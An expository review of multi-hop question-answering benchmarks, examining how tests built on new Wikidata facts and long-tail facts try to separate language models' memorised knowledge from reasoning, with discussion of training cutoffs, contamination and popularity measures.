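# Separating memorised knowledge from multi-hop reasoning by testing language models on new and long-tail facts

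## How a correct multi-hop answer can come from memory or from reasoning

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that depend on two or more linked facts. Researchers use it to test whether large language models can combine separate pieces of information. A correct answer alone is weak evidence that a model has done so, because the model may have seen the answer in its training text or guessed. Some tests try to rule out both possibilities by using facts that the model has probably never learned, either because they became true after its training or because hardly anyone writes about them.

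### One question, two facts

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of test questions that a program generates from Wikidata, contains the question "Who coaches the team that Lionel Messi plays for?" Wikidata is a free, publicly edited knowledge base that stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object. Two triplets answer the question, (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami) and (Inter Miami, head coach, Gerardo Martino). Each fact that the answer depends on is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Inter Miami is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links one hop to the next.

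Martino was the answer in 2024. He stepped down after that year's playoffs, according to Booker (2026) in *Can Inter Miami Achieve Their Super-Club Dreams While Messi Pulls the Strings?*. Javier Mascherano won the league with the club and left in April 2026, when sporting director Guillermo Hoyos filled in. The club appointed Cristian "Kily" González on 27 August 2026, according to *Messi's Inter Miami appoint new coach Gonzalez* (2026), an agency report in the Jamaica Observer.

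If a language model learns facts like these, it does so during training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this store parametric memory. It has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the training data contain little or nothing. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of whether models can predict which research papers get accepted, gives the cutoff of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as January 2025 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as December 2025. González's appointment came after both dates. A model may also lack facts from before its cutoff. GPT-5.5 recognised a substantial fraction of the papers in that study but could not recall the decisions on them, although many of those decisions were public before its cutoff.

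In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question. Testers can instead supply gold documents, which are documents known to contain the facts the question needs. Wu and colleagues, for example, supply the Wikipedia articles on Messi and Martino. Testers can also use retrieval, in which a search system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. In any of these settings, the model may first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought ("Messi plays for Inter Miami; Inter Miami's coach is González"). If it answers straight away, any linking of facts happens inside the network. This is called latent reasoning, and it leaves no written steps to inspect.

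### Four routes to the same name

The easiest way for a model to answer a multi-hop question is to recall the whole combination. The Austrian sports site LAOLA1 headlined its report of González's appointment *Neuer Trainer für Lionel Messi* (2026), "New coach for Lionel Messi", leaving the club out of the headline. A model trained on enough sentences like that one can store the link between Messi and González as a single fact, and then answer the two-hop question in one step. The same is probably true of "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", an example from *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). Any short biography of Hifikepunye Pohamba is likely to contain the answer in one sentence.

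A model can also guess from a pattern. Martino, Mascherano and González are all Argentines, like Messi, so a model with no record of the latest appointment has fewer plausible names to choose from. Trivedi and colleagues give a clearer example from HotpotQA, an older benchmark. The question asks about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The model is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut and then find the novel. But only one person in the accompanying documents is known for a satirical novel, so the model can take a shortcut (any route that skips an intended hop) and find the novel without working out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

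Longer questions do not solve this problem, as a calculation in the same paper shows. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can get the last hop right without the earlier answers with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops then succeeds with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, while the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* regardless of the number of hops. With *p* = 0.8 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds about 41% of the time, less often than a shortcut that works half the time. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which *r* is smaller than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

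The remaining two routes both count as multi-hop reasoning because they involve combining facts. The model may store "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and "González coaches Inter Miami" separately in its parametric memory and link them when it answers a question. Or it may read both facts in documents and link those.

Correct answers often combine memory and reasoning. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of the highest point in the country that hosted the 2010 Winter Olympics. A model might remember that the country was Canada and look up the mountain. This can also happen unintentionally. In the experiments of *Hi-Q* (2026), a system that breaks questions into smaller searches, GPT-5 frequently supplied bridge entities that the search had never returned. A model that answers correctly when given documents may therefore have relied on memory for one of the hops.

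### Why older benchmarks cannot tell the routes apart

MuSiQue was designed to limit answers from memory. It combines existing single-hop questions about Wikipedia text into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, under two conditions. No sub-question should be answerable without its document, and no later sub-question should be answerable once the earlier answer is removed from its wording. To apply the first condition, MuSiQue had two trained reading models attempt each opening sub-question with no text, and kept it only if the predicted answers overlapped with the correct one by less than half on average. It did not run this check on later sub-questions, on the grounds that the second condition already removed some of the bad ones.

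By the standards of 2021 it worked. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model on questions alone, with no documents, and it reached an F1 score of only 4.6 on MuSiQue, against 19.6 on HotpotQA and 27.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, another older benchmark. (F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, here on a scale of 0 to 100. "Barack Obama" scores 80 against "President Barack Obama".)

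Four years later, language models did much better on the same questions without the documents. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B closed-book on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and it scored 26.1 on MuSiQue. The *Hi-Q* experiments also include closed-book scores for two OpenAI models.

| Model, without documents | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
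|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only model, 2021 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.7 | 28.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.1 | 42.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5 | 37.6 | no score given | no score given |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the 2021 model was a small one trained for the purpose and its scores come from different samples, but the trend is still clear. GPT-5 is no longer current, so the closed-book score today is probably higher.

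How much retrieved documents helped Llama-3.3-70B depended heavily on the search system. The best system that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested, which was their own, raised the MuSiQue score to 48.6. A standard keyword search raised it to 28.8, less than three points above the closed-book score (without documents). On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model scored 41.9 with one retriever, slightly lower than without documents. In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) conclude from the closed-book result that a better MuSiQue score is now hard to interpret as progress in reasoning or retrieval.

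The 22.5-point difference between the closed-book score (26.1) and the score with documents (48.6) is not a reliable measure of reasoning over documents. Some of the extra answers may combine a remembered hop with a retrieved one, and some of the closed-book answers may come from sound reasoning over remembered facts. The closed-book score also doesn't show how many answers were recalled whole. A model may have seen the questions themselves, because MuSiQue has been public since 2021 and its sub-questions come from older datasets. A larger model also stores more facts that it can link.

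The preliminary analysis in *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) compared one attempt with search against *k* attempts without it, for several models on six older benchmarks. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are mostly single-hop, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop. The no-search side counted as correct if any of the *k* answers was right. As *k* grew, sampling without search often matched or beat the single attempt with search, including on the multi-hop benchmarks. The paper suggests that search sometimes retrieved distracting or stale passages for those multi-hop questions.

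The comparison is lopsided, and it should not carry too much weight. A model that hits the right name one time in ten, more or less by luck, will hit it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. So the result shows that the right answer is often somewhere among the things the model might say, which is a good deal less than knowing it. But training can close some of that distance. In *SSRL* (2025), researchers trained Llama models to search their own memory in place of the web, and one of them averaged 43.1 across the same six benchmarks with no search engine, including 24.2 on MuSiQue. (The training used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so on those two the model had practice.)

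One fix is to delete every question that models can answer closed-book. *RECON* (2026), which tests how AI agents combine facts from long case files, removed 190 of its 1,604 questions (11.8%) because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the files. *ChainCheck* (2026) applies a similar filter to MuSiQue questions, but notes that the filter reduces answering from memory without eliminating it, and that a question that is hard for the model used as the filter may not be hard for another. The filter also keeps questions for which the model remembers the bridge entity but not the final answer. These questions appear to require two hops but test only one.

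### What a failure shows

So far the trouble has been with right answers. Wrong answers are ambiguous as well, and the ambiguity matters more once the questions concern new or obscure facts. Leave guesses and whole recall aside. The chance that a model answers by working through the hops is then a product:

*P*(correct) = *P*(all the needed facts are available) × *P*(the model links them, given that they are available)

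Only the second factor reflects reasoning. In a closed-book test on facts that the model never saw, the first factor is close to zero, so the score will be too, however well the model links facts. Such a failure shows that the model lacks knowledge, but it is not evidence of weak reasoning.

If GPT-5.5 were asked the Messi question closed-book in the autumn of 2026, the best answer it could give from memory would probably be Mascherano. It might reach that answer by moving correctly from Messi to Inter Miami, and from Inter Miami to the last coach in its training data, but it would still score zero because the answer is out of date.

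*LIVESEARCHBENCH* compares questions about facts that entered Wikidata in late 2021 with questions about facts that entered between May and August 2025. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered 20.9% of the older batch and 7.0% of the newer one when it replied directly. Asking for a chain of thought barely changed these figures (21.8% and 7.1%), as one would expect if the model lacked the facts. Standard retrieval raised its score on the newer batch to 26.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the two batches may differ somewhat in difficulty, but that would not explain why retrieval helped so much more than chain of thought. A similar drop appears on one-hop questions, which require no linking of facts. GPT-4o scored 77.79% on the one-hop questions in MINTQA's popularity set and 21.17% on those in its set of old and new facts.

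Gu and colleagues point out that when a model fails a test on unfamiliar material, the chain of reasoning may have been too hard for it, or it may have lacked background knowledge that it usually relies on. They say this also applies to their own tests with invented names.

New facts can therefore test reasoning only if the model gets them during the test, either in gold documents or through a search that can find them. Gold documents isolate reasoning better because they keep the first factor close to one. With search, the model may also answer wrongly because the search didn't return the right page.

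Using familiar facts avoids the problem of missing knowledge, but the model may then recall the whole answer from memory. Familiar facts test reasoning only if the model has learned each one separately and never seen them combined. The combination in "Who coaches Messi's team?" is too familiar. Another MuSiQue question, which asks what currency is used in the place where Billy Giles died, is better. The intended chain goes from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. Few texts can have mentioned Giles and the currency together. Unfortunately, a model with no knowledge of Giles could still answer correctly by guessing from his name that he was British.

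## Choosing facts that are newer than the model's training data

To test a model on new facts, researchers need facts with known dates and a model with a known training cutoff. Wikidata is a convenient source because it publishes dated snapshots that a program can compare. But a change in Wikidata may not reflect a recent change in the world, and the cutoff dates that developers publish are only approximate.

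### Comparing two snapshots

The simplest procedure is to compare an older and a newer snapshot of a knowledge graph and keep the triplets that appear only in the newer one. He et al. used it for MINTQA-ti, the part of their benchmark that covers old and new facts. Their snapshots date from 21 June 2021 and 5 June 2024. Triplets in both snapshots count as old, and those only in the 2024 snapshot count as new. The new element can be the subject (a company founded in 2022), the relation or the object (a team's new coach).

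*LIVESEARCHBENCH* covers a much shorter window, from May to August 2025, and gives the procedure as a formula. Write *G*<sub>0</sub> for the set of triplets in the older snapshot and *G*<sub>1</sub> for the set in the newer one. Then:

Δ<sup>+</sup> = { *t* : *t* ∈ *G*<sub>1</sub> and *t* ∉ *G*<sub>0</sub> }

Δ° = { (*s*, *r*, *o*<sub>1</sub>) ∈ *G*<sub>0</sub>, (*s*, *r*, *o*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ *G*<sub>1</sub> : *o*<sub>1</sub> ≠ *o*<sub>2</sub> }

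Δ = Δ<sup>+</sup> ∪ Δ°

Δ<sup>+</sup> holds the added triplets. Δ° is meant to hold the updated ones, where the subject and relation stay the same but the object changes. Taken literally, the definition of Δ° also matches facts that haven't changed. If both snapshots list Cristiano Ronaldo as a member of Real Madrid and of Juventus, then Real Madrid in the older snapshot and Juventus in the newer one satisfy *o*<sub>1</sub> ≠ *o*<sub>2</sub>. The definition is also unnecessary, because a triplet with a new object already belongs to Δ<sup>+</sup>. The benchmark's pseudocode uses only the plain difference between the snapshots.

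The program then discards relations that make poor questions, entities with incomplete or ambiguous names, and claims that Wikidata marks as deprecated. It turns the rest into questions at three difficulty levels and keeps only the questions with exactly one answer in the newer snapshot.

### Sorting claims by date

Many Wikidata claims carry a start time and an end time. Wu and colleagues use these fields to build AntiLeakBench from a single snapshot, dated 5 August 2024. Their program works as follows:

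1. Extract all claims for a hand-picked set of relations, such as "member of sports team", with their start and end times.
2. Group the claims by subject and relation, so that all of Messi's teams end up together.
3. Sort each group by start time.
4. Keep a claim if it starts after the model's cutoff and its object differs from the earlier one.

For a model with a 2022 cutoff, the program finds that Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami after the cutoff, and keeps the Inter Miami claim. It skips a player who leaves a club and later returns to it, since that answer may already be in the model's training data. The program then searches Wikipedia's revision history for a version of the relevant article saved after the start date. It accepts the article as a supporting document if its summary names both the subject and the object.

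Date filtering finds fewer facts than snapshot comparison. It misses claims without a start time and facts that replace nothing, such as the location of a new conference. As described, it also assumes that a subject has one object at a time. A club footballer who gets a first call-up to the national team has two current teams, but the program would treat the national team as the replacement for the club.

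### Old facts that arrive late

Date filtering avoids mistaking late entries for new facts. Suppose that in 2023 an editor adds the claim that a footballer joined a small Belgian club in 1998. AntiLeakBench would sort the claim under 1998 and exclude it. A plain comparison of snapshots from 2021 and 2024 would label it new, although newspapers covered the transfer at the time and a model may well have been trained on that coverage. Corrections cause the same problem. If an editor replaces "England" with "Leeds" as someone's place of birth, the triplet is new even though it describes an old event.

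*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) combines the two procedures. It compares snapshots from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023, then checks the dates of whatever changed. The dataset is for testing methods of updating individual facts inside a model.

An entity counts as new only if it is missing from the older snapshot and Wikidata gives it a creation date after that snapshot, such as a date of birth, founding or publication. ChatGPT qualifies, with an inception date of 30 November 2022, so every triplet about it is new. The second condition excludes entities such as a medieval village that an editor added in 2022, because facts about them could already be in the training data of the model to be updated.

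For entities that already existed, a claim is new if it started between the two snapshots and is still true. It is obsolete if it started before the older snapshot and ended between the two. Jobs that someone both took and left in that period are ignored. For a death, the date of death must fall in that period. If no rule fits a claim, the program discards it along with every other claim that has the same subject and relation. A claim without a date in that period can therefore be labelled "new" only if it involves a new entity.

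Of the dataset's 327,688 updates, 155,105 (47%) add a relation that an existing entity lacked in the older snapshot. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that the snapshot may have been missing information that already existed, such as the population of an obscure village. A 2022 population figure is new, but it may replace a 2020 figure that a model has memorised, even though it is listed as an addition.

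Neither He and colleagues nor *LIVESEARCHBENCH* reports how many of their new triplets are late entries. The closest evidence is about Wikipedia. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) measured the time between the first news report of an event and the creation of its Wikipedia page, and most pages fell into its low-lag class. This is only mildly reassuring, because an event with its own page is important enough to attract editors quickly, whereas most triplets concern smaller matters, such as a change of coach at a second-division club. Wikidata may also be slower than Wikipedia because, as Wu and colleagues note, its updates commonly follow Wikipedia's.

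A shorter window does not help and may make the problem worse. If every fact reached Wikidata exactly six months late, all the triplets that appeared between May and August 2025 would describe events from roughly November 2024 to February 2025, before the window opened. Over MINTQA-ti's three years, the same delay would affect only about a sixth of the triplets. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* is protected by the gap between its models and its window. It tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, which He and colleagues had already tested in 2024. A fact that reached Wikidata a few months late would therefore still be newer than their training data, though one that arrived several years late might not be.

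### MINTQA-ti and the models it tested

MINTQA-ti has no such gap. It was tested on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI says has a training cutoff of October 2023. That cutoff falls 27 months into the window of about 35 months that the new facts come from. If the facts were spread evenly over the window, about 77% of them would date from before the cutoff. Those facts are newer than the 2021 snapshot, but GPT-4o could have learned them in training.

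He et al. take GPT-4o's low score on MINTQA-ti as confirmation that the questions go beyond its training data. The dates do not support this for most of the window, so something else must explain much of the low score. Obscurity is a likely cause, since facts that editors had not added by 2021 are probably ones few people write about.

A comparison with GPT-3.5 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI gives a cutoff of September 2021 for a slightly later release of that model, so nearly the whole window falls after it. On questions made entirely of new facts, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 by about five percentage points. The lead should have been far larger if those facts were mostly well-reported events of 2021 to 2023. GPT-3.5 also answered at least 9.7% of these questions correctly, which suggests that some of the facts were older ones added late to Wikidata or were easy to guess. The most common relation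 in MINTQA is "country", and a triplet that places a town in the United Kingdom may be new to Wikidata even though the fact is old.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

A test that uses only facts from after a model's stated cutoff still depends on that date being right. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked several stated cutoffs by measuring which version of Wikipedia each model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they computed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

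Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. RedPajama, an open model whose training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had an effective cutoff of mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. The researchers traced this to web crawls, which contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and to deduplication programs, which miss copies that differ slightly. One of the Falcon models had a Wikipedia cutoff around January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

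To be sure that a fact is new to a model, a benchmark builder needs the latest date in the training data, not the effective cutoff. RedPajama's knowledge of Wikipedia is centred on 2019, but its training data includes text from 2023, so the model may have learned about an event from 2021. The effective cutoff is more useful for checking whether a model is likely to have learned the "old" facts in a benchmark.

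Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *LLMLagBench*, testing models' knowledge of events directly with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They had another model grade each answer from 0 to 2, then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the scores dropped abruptly. The results for six older models show how much the dates can differ.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops |
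|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

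Asking a model for its cutoff date is unreliable. The developers' dates are better, but many models' knowledge doesn't stop at a single point. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these steps may correspond to different phases of training.

If a model's scores drop before its stated cutoff, this does little harm to a test on new facts, because facts from after the cutoff are still new. A drop after the cutoff is more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second drop came seven months after its stated cutoff, so facts from late 2021 could not safely be assumed new to it. Refusals can also lower scores, because developers train many models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and a model that declines may still have the information. When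 Grok 4's scores fell, its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%.

Some developers don't publish a cutoff date. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, found none in DeepSeek's technical reports and could only infer the latest possible date for one of Mistral's models. Anthropic publishes both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Benchmark builders need the training data cutoff, since the reliable knowledge cutoff is for judging what Claude can be trusted on.

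For open-weight models, which anyone can download, researchers can avoid these problems by choosing facts that are newer than the model's release date. The weights do not change after release, so the model cannot have learned about later events. The drawback is that researchers must wait for enough new facts to accumulate. Pęzik and colleagues point out that release dates are less dependable for models that run only on a company's servers.

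Researchers can also train models with a known cutoff. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters trained on web text in order of publication, with a version saved at the end of each year up to 2024. Its developers also removed references to later events from the fine-tuning data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists similar projects, including ChronoGPT, which has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could ask the 2021 and 2023 versions of such a model the same question and see what changes when the fact enters the training data. Comparing older and newer facts in a single model requires different questions for each period, and one set may be harder. The yearly models are small, though, and may be too weak for multi-hop questions even when they know the facts involved.

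### Facts that a model can predict

A model may also get a new fact right without having learned it, because some events follow a schedule. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news stories, including some with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They removed these by hand, along with questions about outcomes that newspapers had already reported, and kept about a fifth of the original set.

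Other facts become public before they take effect. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* gives the example of asking which country will host the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The location may have been announced before the model's cutoff, even though the event is in the future. The start times in AntiLeakBench have the same weakness. One of its questions asks for the spouse of the president of Finland. Alexander Stubb took office on 1 March 2024 but won the election in February, so the answer could be in the training data of a model with a cutoff between the two dates. His marriage is older than both dates, so only the first hop of the question is new. Leaving a few months between the cutoff and the earliest accepted start time would remove most such cases.

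Guessing is harder to eliminate. A model that knows nothing about a tennis semi-final still has a 50% chance of naming the winner if the question mentions both players. After their manual selection, Pęzik and colleagues tested one Polish model on 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and 20 of its answers (7.9%) received full marks. They attribute these to guesses and grading errors. A closed-book score of a few per cent on new facts therefore doesn't prove that the facts were in the training data.

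### AntiLeakBench before and after the cutoff

For AntiLeakBench, Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after their cutoffs. They supplied the supporting Wikipedia articles in every case and instructed the models to answer from them. They asked five models with cutoffs around September 2022, including Vicuna-7B, about facts from 2022, in two-month batches. They asked the other seven, including GPT-4o, about facts from May 2023 to August 2024, in three-month batches. Three of the 12 cutoffs were estimates, and the paper lists GPT-4o's as December 2023, two months later than OpenAI's own date.

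The models answered in two formats. In one, they wrote the answer, and the program checked whether it exactly matched the correct one. In the other, they chose from four options. For single-hop questions, these were the correct answer, the outdated answer, an unrelated answer and "Unknown". Multi-hop questions had a second unrelated answer in place of the outdated one.

The table gives exact-match percentages for some of the models, both with only the gold documents and with seven irrelevant articles added. The figures combine facts from before and after the cutoff.

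| Model | Single-hop, gold only | Single-hop, 7 extra | Multi-hop, gold only | Multi-hop, 7 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5 | 79.2 | 68.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0 | 55.4 | 82.7 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 82.7 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 24.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.8 | 15.3 | 26.0 | 5.4 |

Irrelevant articles greatly reduced the smaller models' scores but barely affected GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ten-point gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions is partly due to how its answers were worded. On F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, the gap with gold documents was only 3.6 points (89.5 on single-hop questions and 85.9 on multi-hop). Vicuna's scores are not directly comparable with the others because it answered questions from a different period.

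To compare results before and after the cutoff, Wu and colleagues used only single-hop questions with gold documents. Most models did worse on facts from after their cutoff. Vicuna's scores began to fall around September 2022, and GPT-4o-mini's after October 2023. Some models' scores fell before their cutoff, which the researchers attribute to how little had yet been written about the most recent events. In the multiple-choice format, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

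These changes are modest. If the 819 single-hop questions were spread evenly over five batches, each batch had about 164. The difference between two batches would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so Mistral-Nemo's drop of 5.5 points could be due to chance. The decline across most of the models is better evidence, but models from the same group answered the same questions, so a harder batch would have lowered all their scores together. A harder batch becomes a less likely explanation the more closely each model's decline follows its own cutoff.

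### Were the early scores too high or the late ones too low?

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination (the presence of test material, or the facts behind it, in the training data) inflated the scores on older facts. On this reading, a model that already knows who plays for which team can answer without using the article, but it has to read the article when the facts are newer. The scores on newer facts are therefore a better measure of its ability.

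But the later scores may also be too low. A model tested on a change that happened after its cutoff has often memorised the previous answer, which now contradicts the article. AntiLeakBench makes such conflicts common, because its date filter keeps a claim only if it replaced an earlier one. The article may add to the problem, because the model was probably trained on an older version of the same page that names the old team.

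Mistral-Nemo's choices fit this explanation well. Correct choices fell by 5.5 points and outdated choices rose by 6.9, while the other two options together fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. If the model's memory had merely stopped helping, some of the new errors should have been "Unknown" or the unrelated answer. This is not conclusive, because a footballer's article usually mentions former teams, and a model with no memory of the player might misread the article and pick one of those. That may be why the model chose the outdated option 6.4% of the time even before the cutoff.

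Both effects can operate at once. Let *B* be the score on facts from before the cutoff, *A* the score on facts from after it, and *N* the score on equally difficult questions for which the model remembers no answer, old or new. Then:

*B* − *A* = (*B* − *N*) + (*N* − *A*)

The first bracket is the inflation that Wu and colleagues describe, and the second is the harm done by outdated memories. The total for Mistral-Nemo is 5.5 points. If *N* were 91%, all of it would be due to outdated memories, and if *N* were 85.5%, all of it would be inflation. AntiLeakBench does not measure *N*, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Facts about new entities could show this, because the model has no earlier answer to remember. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found 132,857 updates of this kind, four times as many as simple replacements.

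For multi-hop questions, the difference affects how to interpret a wrong answer. A model might read in the supplied article that Messi plays for Inter Miami, but fall back on the memorised answer, Paris Saint-Germain, and correctly name that club's coach. It would get no credit for linking the facts, and the gold documents would not have prevented the error. AntiLeakBench cannot show how often this happens, because its multi-hop questions have no outdated option and are left out of its comparison before and after the cutoff.

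## Choosing facts that the training data rarely mention

A model may also lack a fact because hardly anyone has written about it. Benchmark builders don't have to wait for these long-tail facts, as they do for new ones, but it is hard to tell how rare a fact is. The obvious measure is how often it appears in the model's training data. Most developers keep those data secret, so researchers have counted other things instead.

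### Counting mentions of the entity

The simplest measures rate the subject of a question, not the fact itself. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 single-hop questions generated from Wikidata triplets, and rated each question by the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are free to look up, whereas finding every mention of an entity in billions of words takes a lot of computing. They can also be looked up without knowing the answer, which suited the researchers' aim of predicting when a model should search for documents.

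Page views measure how many people read about something, which may differ from how much people write about it. They also give every fact about a subject the same rating, so Messi's current club and the name of his primary school would count as equally popular.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures an entity's popularity by traffic, such as votes on the film site IMDb, or, where traffic data were unavailable, by the number of facts or works recorded for it. It ranks entities by popularity and splits the list into three groups that each account for about a third of total popularity. The most popular group, the head, contains 767 film and programme titles, while the least popular, the tail, contains about 7.5 million. The tail therefore includes titles with a modest following as well as titles that almost nobody has seen.

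Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted each entity's links in Wikidata, meaning the triplets that have it as their subject. They compared entities with 15 to 100 links and entities with fewer than three, bounds they acknowledge are arbitrary. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of questions about the first group and 22.1% about the second. This difference is small, given that the groups' link counts differ at least sevenfold, and the relations can't explain it because the researchers used the same mix of them in both groups.

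One likely reason is that links reflect how much information editors have entered. For example, a program can import an asteroid from a catalogue and attach a dozen claims to it, while a band with a devoted local following may have only two. Rare entities can also share a name with something else, which makes questions about them ambiguous.

### Counting mentions of the fact

A famous person can have obscure attributes, so later benchmarks use counts that are more specific to each fact. To build WiTQA, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, 2024) extracted triplets from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, then counted how often each subject appeared and how often it appeared with a particular relation.

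The two counts can differ widely. George H. W. Bush ranks at the 89.5th percentile as a subject, but the pair (George H. W. Bush, educated at) ranks at only the 41.8th. A question about his university would therefore count as easy by the entity measure but fairly obscure by the pair count. GPT-3.5 answered it correctly (Yale). Biographies and newspapers mention where he studied, even if Wikipedia's summaries seldom do.

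Accuracy in WiTQA rose steadily with both counts, but not with page views. The comparison somewhat favours the pair count, because Maekawa and colleagues sampled their questions to cover its full range. Mallen and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose with page views, although the correlation was only about 0.4 for GPT-3 and weaker for smaller models.

The pair count still groups different answers together. Messi's count for "member of sports team" would include every mention of Barcelona, so it would be high even for a question about a club where he barely played. He and colleagues avoid this in MINTQA-pop, the part of MINTQA that covers popular and unpopular facts, by counting the whole triplet. Their procedure has four steps:

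1. Run REBEL, an automatic extraction tool, over the text of Wikipedia from 1 May 2024. It turns sentences into rough triplets made of words from the text.
2. Match the words to Wikidata entries with a second program, WikiMapper, and discard any triplet that Wikidata doesn't contain.
3. Count how often each remaining triplet occurs across Wikipedia.
4. Divide the triplets into popular and unpopular ones according to this count. The description of the procedure gives no threshold.

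Checking against Wikidata removes many of the false triplets that the extraction tool produces, but it can't restore mentions the tool missed. A widely reported fact may therefore look rare if writers tend to phrase it in ways the tool doesn't recognise. Wikipedia's editors also have little reason to repeat a fact, whereas the wider web may state it thousands of times. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not reflect what models were trained on.

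A more basic problem is that a model has probably been trained on even the unpopular facts in MINTQA-pop, because each one appears in Wikipedia at least once and most developers train on Wikipedia. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 63% of the questions made only of unpopular facts, compared with 23% of those made only of new facts.

### Counting in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a program to identify entities in 2.1 terabytes of text that developers had used for training. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question, they then counted the documents containing both its main entity and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

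This overcounts. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A document that mentions George H. W. Bush and Yale, for example, might be about his son, who also studied there.

Counting the documents that mention the question's entity, or those that mention the answer, is easier than counting the documents that mention both. Each of these simpler counts also predicted accuracy across all the questions. But neither did so among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, which are the ones that matter most here. Page views and Wikidata links probably have the same weakness, since they also measure a single entity.

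The table shows what each measure would count for one question, "Where did George H. W. Bush study?"

| Measure | What it counts | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to Bush's Wikipedia article | Mallen and colleagues |
| Wikidata links | Triplets with Bush as subject | Kumar and colleagues |
| Subject and relation | Mentions in Wikipedia summaries of any place where Bush studied | Maekawa and colleagues |
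| Whole triplet | Statements in Wikipedia that Bush studied at Yale | He and colleagues |
| Subject and answer | Training documents that mention both Bush and Yale | Kandpal and colleagues |

Later studies counted more strictly how often two names appear together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public, and counts two names only if they fall within the same training sequence, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. Counts over whole documents were about 6% higher. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trains its own models on the text it counts, and requires both names to be in the same sentence. This removes many accidental pairings, but it also misses facts stated with a pronoun in place of a name, as in "He studied at Yale."

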